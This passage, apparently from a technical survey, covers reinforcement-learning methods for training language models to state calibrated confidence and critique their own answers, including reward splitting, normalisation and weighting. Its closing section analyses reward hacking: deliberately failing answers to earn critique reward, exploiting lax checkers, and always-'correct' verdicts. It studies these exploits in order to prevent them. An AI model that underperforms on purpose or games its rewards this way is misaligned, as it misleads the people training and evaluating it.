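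The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five sets of varying difficulty. Average accuracy was 60.8% with DCPO, 60.4% with ordinary GRPO and 56.5% with RLCR. Calibration error was 0.128 with DCPO and 0.139 with RLCR, compared with 0.372 for the GRPO model when asked to state its confidence. Results were similar for a 14B model on the same sets, where average accuracy was 64.5% with DCPO and 59.8% with RLCR, and calibration error was 0.135 and 0.140. DCPO's advantage over RLCR was mainly in accuracy.

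Ma and colleagues tested the separation by removing it from DCPO. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is the most direct evidence for splitting the rewards, but summing alone can't explain an error of 0.258, because RLCR also uses a summed reward and had an error of only 0.139.

The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much the group's success rate counted towards the confidence target. The mask prevents this target from directly affecting the answer's tokens, but answer accuracy still ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%. Shared parameters or chance can evidently shift accuracy by 2.4 points, not far below the 3.5 points lost without separation.

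### Does calibration conflict with accuracy?

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the two goals conflict in an overconfident model. Each possible output $y$ has a correctness $R(y)$ and a confidence $\phi(y)$. The model's accuracy $r$ and confidence $c$ on a problem are the averages of these over its outputs, and a loss $\ell(c, r)$ penalises the gap between them. The proof finds that the inner product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient is

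$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

If this is negative, a small step that improves one goal worsens the other. For example, suppose a model sometimes solves equations carefully, when it is confident and usually right, and sometimes guesses, when it is less confident and usually wrong. Training could lower its average confidence by making it guess more often, but that would also lower its accuracy.

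The proof assumes that average confidence exceeds accuracy and that more confident outputs are right more often than less confident ones. Both assumptions are plausible for these models. The proof measures the angle between gradients with the Fisher information matrix, which accounts for how strongly each parameter affects the output probabilities. The simple covariance formula holds only if the model can adjust the probability of each output independently.

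A further assumption does more of the work. The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target when it differentiates the calibration loss, and at this step it cites an "Assumption 3" that is missing from its list. But an overconfident model can also close the gap by getting more answers right. With the squared gap as the loss, including this effect changes the inner product to

$$2(c-r)\big[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\big].$$

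This is never negative for an overconfident model, so the conflict disappears. The reason is that confidence lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the covariance from exceeding the variance of correctness.

The proof also treats the confidence of each output as fixed, so the model can become less confident only by writing different outputs. When the confidence has its own tokens, the model can keep the answer and write a lower number. The derivation in the previous section showed that the answer's reward has no average effect on those tokens, so lowering the number doesn't oppose it. Any direct conflict has to come from the confidence reward acting on the answer's tokens, and a mask prevents this.

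The proof also does not apply to RLCR, which scores the confidence of each answer separately. If a model states the same confidence $q$ for right and wrong answers, the Brier term gives a right answer $2q-1$ more reward than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9 the difference is 0.8, so in an overconfident model the calibration term rewards accuracy.

Low confidence is more of a problem for RLCR. Adding the correctness reward raises the total benefit of being right to $2q$, which is close to zero when the stated confidence $q$ is near 0. This could explain why RLCR matched DCPO on the easier MATH-500 problems, at 90.2%, but solved only 32.8% of the harder AIME 2024 problems, compared with DCPO's 41.6%. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that over 99% of an RLCR model's confidences on one competition set were in the lowest or highest bin, so values near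 0 occur. The explanation is tentative, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the benefit when every answer in a group has the same low confidence.

### Comparisons by other groups

Three other groups reran both methods on Qwen3-8B. The third group, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), repeated their runs with three random seeds in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The table shows average accuracy in percent and calibration error. The groups used different test sets and training settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

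| Comparison | Accuracy: answer reward only | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: DCPO | ECE: RLCR | ECE: DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ma and colleagues, code | 51.4 | 48.2 | 51.5 | 0.186 | 0.175 |
| Ni and colleagues, mathematics | 63.8 | 53.9 | 58.8 | 0.105 | 0.139 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
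| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 0.075 | 0.153 |

DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in five of the six comparisons, by 2.3 to 4.9 points. It was better calibrated in three and worse in the other three. A designer can reasonably expect DCPO to preserve more accuracy than RLCR, but not to produce better confidence estimates.

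These comparisons don't isolate the mask's effect, because the two methods also use different scores and targets. In the runs by Ni and colleagues, only RLCR had the model write an analysis before stating its confidence. Fan and colleagues used the same output format for both methods, and DCPO's four-point lead in mathematics was much larger than the variation between seeds. Their results are therefore the best independent evidence that DCPO loses less accuracy. DCPO's improper score may be one reason for its poorer calibration there.

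Accuracy can fall even with a mask. Ni and colleagues found DCPO five points less accurate than training on answers alone, and they attribute the loss to the parameters that the answer and the confidence share. Joint objectives don't always reduce accuracy. RLCR had the highest accuracy in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, and *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a joint objective that matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy while preventing the usual decline in calibration.

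### Why stated confidence collapses to a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model sometimes writes it. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models before this training and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers had high values too.

The policy gradient is slow to change a model's habit of writing the same confidence value, because the average gradient on each value's logit is proportional to how often the model writes that value. If a model writes 0.95 in 98% of cases, the absolute values of these average gradients under a Brier reward sum to at most 0.04, however wrong 0.95 may be. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the Minerva problems than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

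Wang and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 solutions per problem and replaced each stated confidence with the average of the problem's success rate and the solution's own result. They then selected an equal number of examples for each confidence value and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct solutions. In mathematics, this fine-tuning lowered RLCR's calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 and DCPO's from 0.122 to 0.104. RLCR, which sums the rewards, was then better calibrated than DCPO.

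#### CREDO

Fan and colleagues stopped sampling the number altogether. In their method, CREDO, the model writes an answer and an analysis, and the software then reads the probabilities of two reserved tokens that stand for high and low confidence. If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are their logits, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\pi_\theta(H)}{\pi_\theta(H)+\pi_\theta(L)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the confidence is 0.75. This value varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can reduce its squared error as in supervised learning, without having to sample a better number first. The target for the confidence mixes the answer's own result with the group's success rate, as in DCPO. The answer and the analysis have separate rewards, and masks apply each reward to its own tokens.

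CREDO solved 75.2% of the mathematics problems with a calibration error of 0.103, and 60.0% of the programming problems with an error of 0.064. On both sets of problems, it was more accurate than DCPO and RLCR in the same study and had a lower calibration error. Its finer confidence scale also helps someone who wants to withhold doubtful answers, because it offers more possible cut-offs. In mathematics there were 372, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% were right with CREDO, 94.1% with DCPO and 91.0% with RLCR.

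Most of the improvement in calibration comes from training the two tokens directly. In a single-seed test on mathematics, training them through a reward instead raised the error from 0.094 to 0.262.

The gain in accuracy depends partly on using the stated confidence to weight the answer's advantage. CREDO increases the size of the advantage when the result is far from the stated confidence, as with a confident mistake or an unexpected success. Without this weighting, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% in mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% in code. The confidence changes how much the model learns from an answer, but the checker still determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. Complete separation would rule out this weighting.

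#### A separate predictor

A designer who needs only a confidence score can get it from a separate network instead of the language model. Ni and colleagues trained a small network, CoCal, to predict correctness from the language model's internal activations. They saved the activations and the checker's results from each rollout of ordinary GRPO training, and trained CoCal on them afterwards in about 15 seconds. Because CoCal's parameters are separate from the language model's, accuracy stayed at GRPO's 63.8%, and the calibration error was 0.096. On factual questions, which are far from the mathematics used in training, a version that also used the group's success rate had a calibration error of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO.

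This avoids the interference that a mask doesn't remove, but it requires access to the model's internal activations and doesn't improve the model's own statements of confidence.

### Separate confidences for seeing and reasoning

Dividing a critique into parts helps only if training gives a different signal for each part. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images, where a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning. The model describes the image and states a visual confidence, then reasons and states a second confidence. The software combines the two with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45.

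When the researchers asked a 4B model for two numbers but scored only their combination, the results were almost the same as with RLCR. Calibration error was 0.164 versus RLCR's 0.167, and accuracy was 70.1% versus 70.4%.

The researchers had no labels for whether the model had read an image correctly, so they built a substitute target for the visual confidence. The target is high when hiding 80% of the image changes the model's predictions a lot and when the model is sure of each word in its description. Adding this target lowered the error to 0.121 and raised accuracy to 71.5%. They then strengthened the penalty on the least certain words of the description when the output as a whole did badly, which lowered the error to 0.098 and raised accuracy to 72.7%.

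The method still sums its rewards and does not use a mask to separate the answer from the confidence. The improvement came from giving the visual confidence its own target and from assigning credit more finely within the description.

### From a number to a written critique

DCPO usually preserved accuracy, which is a reason to try a mask with written critiques too, but the benefit may be quite different in size. A stated confidence takes up a few tokens, while a critique can run to thousands, so training the critique may change the shared parameters much more.

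A written critique also needs more than the Brier score, which can't detect an invented fault behind a well-calibrated 0.3.

Some of these experiments included written analyses, which affected calibration by different amounts. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues told their trained model to skip the analysis, and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking an answer-only model to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the analysis.

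Fan and colleagues found almost the reverse when they trained CREDO without an analysis. Calibration barely changed, but accuracy fell from 75.3% to 70.9% in mathematics and from 61.4% to 58.7% in code. Each figure comes from one seed. The analysis comes after the answer and can't change it, so any real effect on accuracy must have come through the shared parameters during training.

Neither study rewarded the analysis for being true. RLCR gave the analysis the same total reward as the rest of the output, and CREDO rewarded it when the confidence that followed was close to the target. A designer could still use CREDO's two tokens for the verdict of a written critique, since "correct" or "incorrect" is also a choice between two options. The designer would then train the verdict directly, and could train the reasons by policy gradient with a separate score for whether the stated faults exist.

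## Weighting and normalising the two rewards

The answer and the critique have separate scores, but each training step makes only one update to the model's parameters. If one score varies more between rollouts or applies to many more tokens, it can determine most of that update, so the model learns little from the other.

### Normalising before or after adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide differences when the reward is a sum. Suppose a model attempts the equation from earlier sections twice, and the answer and the critique can each earn 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. An attempt that earns both rewards therefore gets the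 same advantage as one that earns only one.

The GDPO method normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The table shows the advantage of the rollout with the correct answer under GDPO, GRPO and a split reward. The other rollout's advantage has the same size and the opposite sign.

| Wrong rollout | Correct rollout | Totals | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | Split: answer tokens | Split: critique tokens |
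|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1, "this solution is correct" | x = 11, "step 3 is wrong" | 0 and 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| x = −1, "this solution is correct" | x = 11, "this solution is correct" | 0 and 2 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| x = −1, "step 3 is wrong" | x = 11, "step 3 is wrong" | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

GDPO also loses the signal in the last row. When two equally weighted rewards have the same total in every rollout, one rises by as much as the other falls, so their normalised values cancel. The paper gives three rollouts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 as an example of GDPO preserving a difference, but the two normalised rewards also sum to zero in each of those rollouts. A mask avoids the problem because it never adds the two advantages.

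GDPO also normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct format in 80.7% of outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tested GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, which keeps reward totals of 0 and 1 distinct from totals of 0 and 2. Accuracy was 29.3%, lower than with either method, and the model never learned the format.

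In the mathematics experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. With GRPO, a 1.5B model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while with GDPO it kept rising. The GDPO model solved 29.4% of the AIME problems and the GRPO model 23.1%. Across three models and five problem sets, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of fifteen comparisons and had fewer overlong outputs in all fifteen. None of these experiments included a critique.

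### The reward that varies more dominates

Adding rewards before normalising also changes their relative weights. If a designer gives the answer's and critique's rewards the weights $w_a$ and $w_c$, and their standard deviations within a group are $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_c$, the advantage of the sum is

$$A_i = \frac{w_a\sigma_a}{\sigma}\,\hat A_i^a + \frac{w_c\sigma_c}{\sigma}\,\hat A_i^c,$$

where $\hat A_i^a$ and $\hat A_i^c$ are the separately normalised advantages and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. Suppose half the answers are correct, so that $\sigma_a$ is 0.5, and a grader gives all the critiques similar marks, with a $\sigma_c$ of 0.05. With equal weights, the critique then counts a tenth as much as the answer.

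Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Two is better than one*, where they trained a 1.5B model without a checker. They rewarded the model for giving the same answer as other rollouts and, separately, for being certain about its next tokens. When they added the rewards before normalising, the gradient from the certainty reward was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from the agreement reward. After 280 steps, the model solved 46.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 67.2% when they normalised each reward first. The gap was probably this large because the dominant certainty reward was a bad one. A model trained on it alone eventually solved none of the problems.

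The balance can also shift during training. A reward of 0 or 1 with success rate $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.14 at 98%. A summed reward therefore gives more weight to the part whose success rate is closer to 50%.

Separate normalisation enlarges small differences in reward that may be noise. If a grader gives four critiques 0.84, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.85, their advantages are −1.41, +1.41, 0 and 0, even if the grader would rank them differently on a second pass. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in such updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Setting a minimum for $\sigma_c$, at about the size of the grader's inconsistency, would limit the problem.

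### Correlated rewards

The standard deviation of a summed reward also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_c.$$

In the earlier groups of four rollouts, a correct answer with an accurate critique had an advantage of +1.41 when the two rewards were unrelated. When the model approved everything, the rewards were perfectly correlated and the same rollout got only +1. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes this adjustment as useful because it makes the update smaller when the rewards rise and fall together. But a reward on a large scale can make the adjustment negligible. In the paper's example with three rewards, two are almost perfectly correlated, but the third accounts for 91.1% of the total variance.

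Their method replaces every variance and covariance in the denominator with the corresponding correlation. For two rewards, this gives

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sqrt{2 + 2\rho} + \varepsilon},$$

where $R_i$ is the weighted total, $\mu$ is its mean and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator is the same for every rollout in a group, so CorrGRPO changes how much each group counts but not the direction of its update. A critique reward that varies too little is still a small part of $R_i$, so this method doesn't solve the problem that Joarder and colleagues measured.

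Hu and colleagues used seven rewards to train models of four sizes to write programs. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher with CorrGRPO than with GRPO. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points better for the largest, so its advantage over GRPO seems to depend on the task and the rewards.

CorrGRPO's formula can produce extreme advantages when the two rewards are for an answer and a verdict on it. Suppose the model writes four solutions, two of them correct, and rejects all four. Each output then earns exactly one of the two rewards, so $\rho$ is −1 and only $\varepsilon$ remains in the denominator. With the weights from DeepSeekMath-V2, 0.76 and 0.24, each output's total reward is 0.26 away from the mean. GRPO would give advantages of ±1, but CorrGRPO with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 would give ±2,600. A designer who uses CorrGRPO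 with unequal weights should set a much higher minimum for the denominator.

### Normalising by role

PPO doesn't need groups of rollouts, but its implementations usually normalise advantages over the whole batch. If a model alternates between answers and verdicts, as in PAG, the two then share a mean and standard deviation. Suppose the advantages are ±0.2 for answers and ±1 for verdicts, with equal numbers of tokens. The shared standard deviation is 0.72, so normalisation turns the advantages into ±0.28 and ±1.39. Jiang and colleagues normalise answers and verdicts separately, which gives ±1 for both.

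Separate normalisation made no difference by itself on MATH500, where a 1.5B model's final accuracy was 64.7% with or without it. Adding the bonus for improved second attempts lowered accuracy to 64.4% under shared normalisation and raised it to 65.2% under separate normalisation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the verdicts' advantages had been weakening the effect of the bonus. That is plausible, but the half-point gain could also be variation between training runs.

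If only some rollouts contain a second attempt, the comparison of second-attempt rewards should leave out the others. *Learning to Correct* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that normalises the rewards for each attempt over the rollouts that reach it. This works poorly when few rollouts reach the second attempt. If only one in a group does, there is no other second-attempt reward to compare it with, so that attempt's advantage is zero.

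### Dilution by length

Suppose an output has 4,000 tokens and 400 of them are the critique. GRPO divides by the length of the output, so each critique token gets a weight of 1/4,000. If the critique were a separate output, the weight would be 1/400. A mask that leaves the divisor unchanged therefore makes the critique's gradient ten times smaller than if the critique were trained separately.

Ma and colleagues use this divisor in DCPO, where the confidence takes up only a few tokens. DCPO still reduced calibration error substantially, so dilution doesn't always prevent learning, at least when the model has to learn only a number. Fan and colleagues use the same divisor for CREDO's written analysis but train the confidence with a separate loss.

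Dividing by the length of the whole output also makes the critique's update depend on the length of the answer. A 400-token critique gets four times as much weight after an answer of 1,600 tokens as after one of 7,600. If the model's longer answers are more likely to be wrong, training will give less weight to the critiques of those answers.

The simplest correction is to multiply the critique's advantage by the ratio of all tokens to critique tokens, here 10. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which trains one model in several roles, describes a mask that can select a single role's tokens, and it divides by the number of tokens selected. When the answer and the critique contribute to the same update, each needs its own divisor.

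A full correction can give the critique too much weight. The basic policy gradient sums over tokens without normalising, and *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a model that states its confidence before it answers. Multiplying the critique's advantage by 10 is therefore a choice of weight rather than a fix for an error. One way to compare the two parts is by the size of the gradient with respect to their tokens' log-probabilities, which grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If all advantages are ±1 and the loss is averaged over all 4,000 tokens, the answer's gradient is three times as large as the critique's. Multiplying the critique's advantage by 3 makes the two gradients equal, while multiplying it by 10 makes the critique's gradient more than three times as large as the answer's.

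*Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a model that gives a one-token verdict followed by about 278 tokens of reasons. When all tokens had equal weight, the model learned to write fluent reasons but neglected the verdict. When the researchers multiplied the verdict's weight by 50, the gradients exploded, and training became stable only after they capped the loss for each token.

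Critiques also vary in length. *ARLArena* (2026) explains that averaging over all tokens in a batch gives long outputs more total weight, while averaging within each output first gives the tokens of short outputs more weight. A critique that locates an error is often longer than an approval. Suppose two accurate critiques have 600 tokens each and two false approvals have 100 each. Averaging over all tokens gives the accurate critiques six times the total weight, so training encourages them much more than it discourages the false approvals. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) removes this imbalance by averaging separately over outputs with positive advantages and outputs with negative advantages.

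Weighting long and short outputs unevenly can also lead to longer critiques. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains a model to judge written proofs, longer outputs received larger total updates, which encouraged the model to write more before reaching a verdict. This uneven weighting was a major source of instability.

### Groups without signal

If every critique in a group earns the same score, every critique's advantage is zero. With a split reward, the model still learns from the answer tokens in that group, but not from the critique tokens.

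Groups in which every verdict is accurate become common as the critiques improve. If each verdict in a group of eight is accurate with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all eight are accurate 43% of the time. With probability 0.95, this rises to 66%. The share is probably higher in practice, because a model tends to judge all its solutions to an easy problem correctly.

Groups in which every critique fails are more harmful. A model that gets a problem wrong eight times and approves every answer earns eight critique scores of 0, so nothing discourages the approvals. Learning begins only when a rollout rejects its answer. That critique then gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. Larger groups make such a rollout more likely. Another option is to compare critique scores with the average over the whole batch. If that average is 0.8, each false approval gets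 a negative advantage even when the whole group fails. However, this adds noise, because critiques of easy problems all get positive advantages.

Training software that drops groups with equal rewards should check the two rewards separately. If it checks only the answer reward, it will drop groups in which every answer is wrong but one critique marks its answer as wrong. If it checks only the total, it will drop groups in which the model's critiques reject every answer, even though both rewards vary.

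### Choosing the weights

A small change in a weight may have no visible effect. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong outputs barely changed. Only a reduction to 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised a 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong outputs rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

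Rewarding a critique only when the answer is correct would be a mistake, because the model would then earn nothing for recognising a wrong answer. A similar condition does suit rewards within the critique. For example, a designer can reward the reasons only when the verdict is accurate.

The following procedure starts with separate rewards for the answer and the critique, then searches for the smallest effective critique weight, because updates from the critique reward can harm the answers through shared parameters.

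1. Sample groups of rollouts from the untrained model on a few hundred problems. For each reward, record the standard deviation within groups and the share of groups in which it varies. Also record the average length of each part.
2. Normalise each reward separately, with a minimum standard deviation, and divide each part by its average length in the batch.
3. Compute the gradient of each part with respect to the model's parameters on a few batches, and adjust the critique's weight until the two are of similar size.
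4. Run short pilots with that weight, a quarter of it and four times as much, along with a run that rewards only answers. Compare answer accuracy, and measure verdict accuracy separately for correct and wrong answers.
5. Choose the smallest weight beyond which the verdicts stop improving, and repeat the measurements during the full run, since the variances and lengths will change.

A designer who sums the rewards also has to check that the weights don't give deliberate failure a higher total reward, which the next section covers. The table lists some signs that the weights or the normalisation are wrong.

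| Sign during training | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become less accurate than in the answer-only run while verdicts improve | The critique has too much weight | Lower its weight or train the parts in turn |
| Verdicts don't improve although critique scores vary within groups | The critique's gradient is too small | Normalise separately and correct for length |
| Few groups have varying critique scores, and nearly all verdicts are the same | The model has settled on one verdict | Use larger groups and balance correct and wrong answers |
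| The gradient jumps on groups with nearly equal scores | The standard deviation is close to zero | Raise its minimum or drop those groups |
| Critiques get longer but verdicts don't improve | Long critiques get larger updates | Change how the loss averages over tokens |

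## Ways of earning the critique reward without better work

When a designer adds the answer and critique rewards together, their relative weights determine whether a model can increase its total reward by answering badly on purpose. Other exploits remain even when a mask separates the two rewards.

### Failing on purpose

Suppose the answer's reward has weight $w_a$ and the critique's has weight $w_c$. A real attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and the model judges its real attempts accurately with probability $q$. On average, a real attempt earns $w_a p + w_c q$. A line of nonsense followed by "this is wrong" earns $w_c$, because the model can judge nonsense without error. The nonsense pays more when

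$$p < \frac{w_c}{w_a}(1-q).$$

The table gives this threshold for the weights in DeepSeekMath-V2 and for equal weights.

| Accuracy of critiques of real attempts | Weights 0.76 and 0.24 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2% | 10% |
| 70% | 9.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 50% |

With the DeepSeek weights and critiques that are 90% accurate, failing on purpose increases the model's reward only on problems it solves less than about 3% of the time. Equal weights raise that limit to 10%. Shao and colleagues graded proofs on a scale, but the formula still holds if $p$ is the average proof score and $q$ is the average critique reward. Both averages tend to be low on hard proofs, so the last row may describe those proofs better than the first row does.

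The model could instead make a real attempt and then reject it. That would earn $w_a p + w_c(1-p)$ on average, which is more than $w_c$ whenever the answer has the larger weight. The best policy under the DeepSeek weights therefore never includes deliberate failure. But training adjusts the answers to suit the critiques the model currently writes. If the model still approves many of its wrong answers, it can raise its reward either by rejecting more of them or by writing answers so bad that it no longer approves them. Summing the two rewards does not ensure that it learns to reject more wrong answers before it learns to write worse ones.

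The threshold also does not guarantee that a model will write empty answers only on hard problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes experiments with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers as well as the right one. The experiments held the rate of false acceptance fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Models exploited the checker more when more problems shared one, and the effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. An empty answer looks the same on every problem, so a model that learns to write one on hard problems may start to write it on problems it could solve.

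#### Evidence from confidence training

The clearest measurements come from rewards that score only the stated confidence. In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the Brier penalty alone, the reward used in an earlier method called SaySelf. They compared it with an answer reward, RLCR and their own method, C3RL. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on held-out questions of the kind used in training, averaged over three seeds.

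| Training | Llama 3B: accuracy | Llama 3B: ECE | Qwen 7B: accuracy | Qwen 7B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 0.134 | 45.3% | 0.448 |
| Answer reward only | 45.9% | 0.463 | 66.6% | 0.285 |
| Brier penalty only | 13.1% | 0.060 | 55.0% | 0.075 |
| RLCR | 43.3% | 0.072 | 65.1% | 0.109 |
| C3RL | 49.1% | 0.142 | 64.4% | 0.076 |

With the Brier penalty alone, the Llama model became the best calibrated of the five but lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. The Qwen model improved on these questions, but its average accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell from 46.1% to 34.1%.

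The models' initial confidence may explain the difference. The Brier penalty is smaller for a right answer than for a wrong one only when the stated confidence is above 0.5. The Llama model's average confidence can't have been much above 0.5 at the start, since its accuracy was 37.2% and its calibration error only 0.134. The Qwen model's calibration error of 0.448 suggests an average confidence near 0.9, so at first its penalty was much smaller for right answers than for wrong ones.

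The fall in accuracy fits Damani and colleagues' warning that models trained only for calibration may give deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0. They expected this mainly in larger models, but here the smaller model was the one that lost accuracy on questions like those in training. The fall could also have happened because training damaged the model's abilities.

Adding an answer reward removes most of the problem without a mask. RLCR brought the Llama model's accuracy back to 43.3%, still 2.6 points below training on answers alone. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to deliberately wrong answers given with low confidence, but we can't distinguish these from honest mistakes using their accuracy figures.

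#### Making an attempt worthwhile

C3RL discourages deliberate failure by comparing the model's results with its results before training. Yang and colleagues first sampled ten answers to each question from the starting model. During training, the model lost reward if it failed a question it had answered correctly all ten times, and gained extra reward if it solved one it had always failed. This adjustment raised the Llama model's accuracy from 47.3% to 49.1%. It doesn't apply to questions with mixed results, which made up about 68,000 of the 106,000 in the training set.

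The same record can reveal the exploit whichever reward is used. Deliberate failure is likely if the trained model gives short, empty or absurd answers to questions that the starting model reliably solved, and then correctly rejects those answers. Average reward won't reveal the exploit, because the exploit raises it.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, changed the reward for agents that answer questions by searching for documents. Under RLCR, a right answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. They call this the "safe failure" loophole. If $c$ is the stated confidence, their reward is

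$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-c)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 c^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Every right answer now earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. The change matters most for hard questions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success and says so. With both weights set to 1, an attempt earns 0.0525 on average, compared with 0.0025 under RLCR and 0 for a deliberate failure.

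Xuan and colleagues write that the new reward closes the loophole, but an overconfident model can still gain by failing deliberately. If it states a confidence of 0.9 on every real attempt, then under RLCR a deliberate failure with a confidence of 0 earns a higher expected reward whenever a real attempt has less than a 45% chance of success. The new reward lowers that threshold to 29%. Xuan and colleagues also tried cutting the Brier penalty to a third of its usual weight, which lowers it to 21%. A margin between right and wrong answers therefore reduces the incentive to fail deliberately, but an overconfident model can still have one.

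A designer who has to sum the rewards can use the threshold to choose the weights. If critiques of real attempts are 80% accurate and the model solves every training problem at least 5% of the time, the critique's weight can be up to a quarter of the answer's. No weight is safe for problems the model never solves unless its critiques are perfect, so it is better to leave those problems out of the critique reward.

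### Giving the same verdict every time

Even with a mask, a critic can earn reward by always giving the verdict that is usually right. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are right. A critic that always writes "correct" earns 0.90 on average. A critic that accepts 90% of the right answers and catches 60% of the wrong ones is more useful, but it earns only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, so training would favour the critic that always writes "correct".

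| Share of right answers | Always "correct" | Always "incorrect" | Useful critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The useful critic earns the most when between 31% and 86% of the answers are right. Outside that range, it must be more accurate to beat a constant verdict. As a model improves during training, it can therefore lose the incentive to check its answers.

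Balancing right and wrong answers reverses the ranking (middle row). To balance their batches, Chen and colleagues first sampled solutions, then discarded malformed ones and questions on which every attempt failed, and finally chose which of the remaining solutions to judge.

This works when the critique has its own prompt. If the model writes the answer and the critique in one pass, the designer can weight the critique rewards instead. If 90% of the answers are right, a weight of 0.56 after a right answer and 5 after a wrong one gives both groups the same total weight. A critic that always gives the same verdict then earns 0.50, and the useful critic earns 0.75.

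The large weight also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts no wrong answers but rejects 2% of the right ones, about 15% of the answers it marks as wrong are right. Each of these mistakes counts nine times as much as a correct label on a right answer.

A critic trained on balanced examples will also reject too many answers in ordinary use, where most answers are right. Among 1,000 answers of which 900 are right, the useful critic rejects 60 wrong ones and 90 right ones, so only 40% of its rejections are justified. If the critic outputs a probability that an answer is right, the designer can correct for the change in proportions by multiplying the odds of being right, in this case by nine. A probability of 0.5 on balanced data then becomes 0.9.

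Overall verdict accuracy doesn't show whether a critic gives every answer the same verdict, so a designer should separately track the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. A critic that always approves accepts 100% of right answers and catches 0% of wrong ones. The problem is worse when the model's verdict also serves as the answer's reward, because approving everything then raises both rewards. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this collapse, which the next section covers.

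### Middling scores and empty solutions

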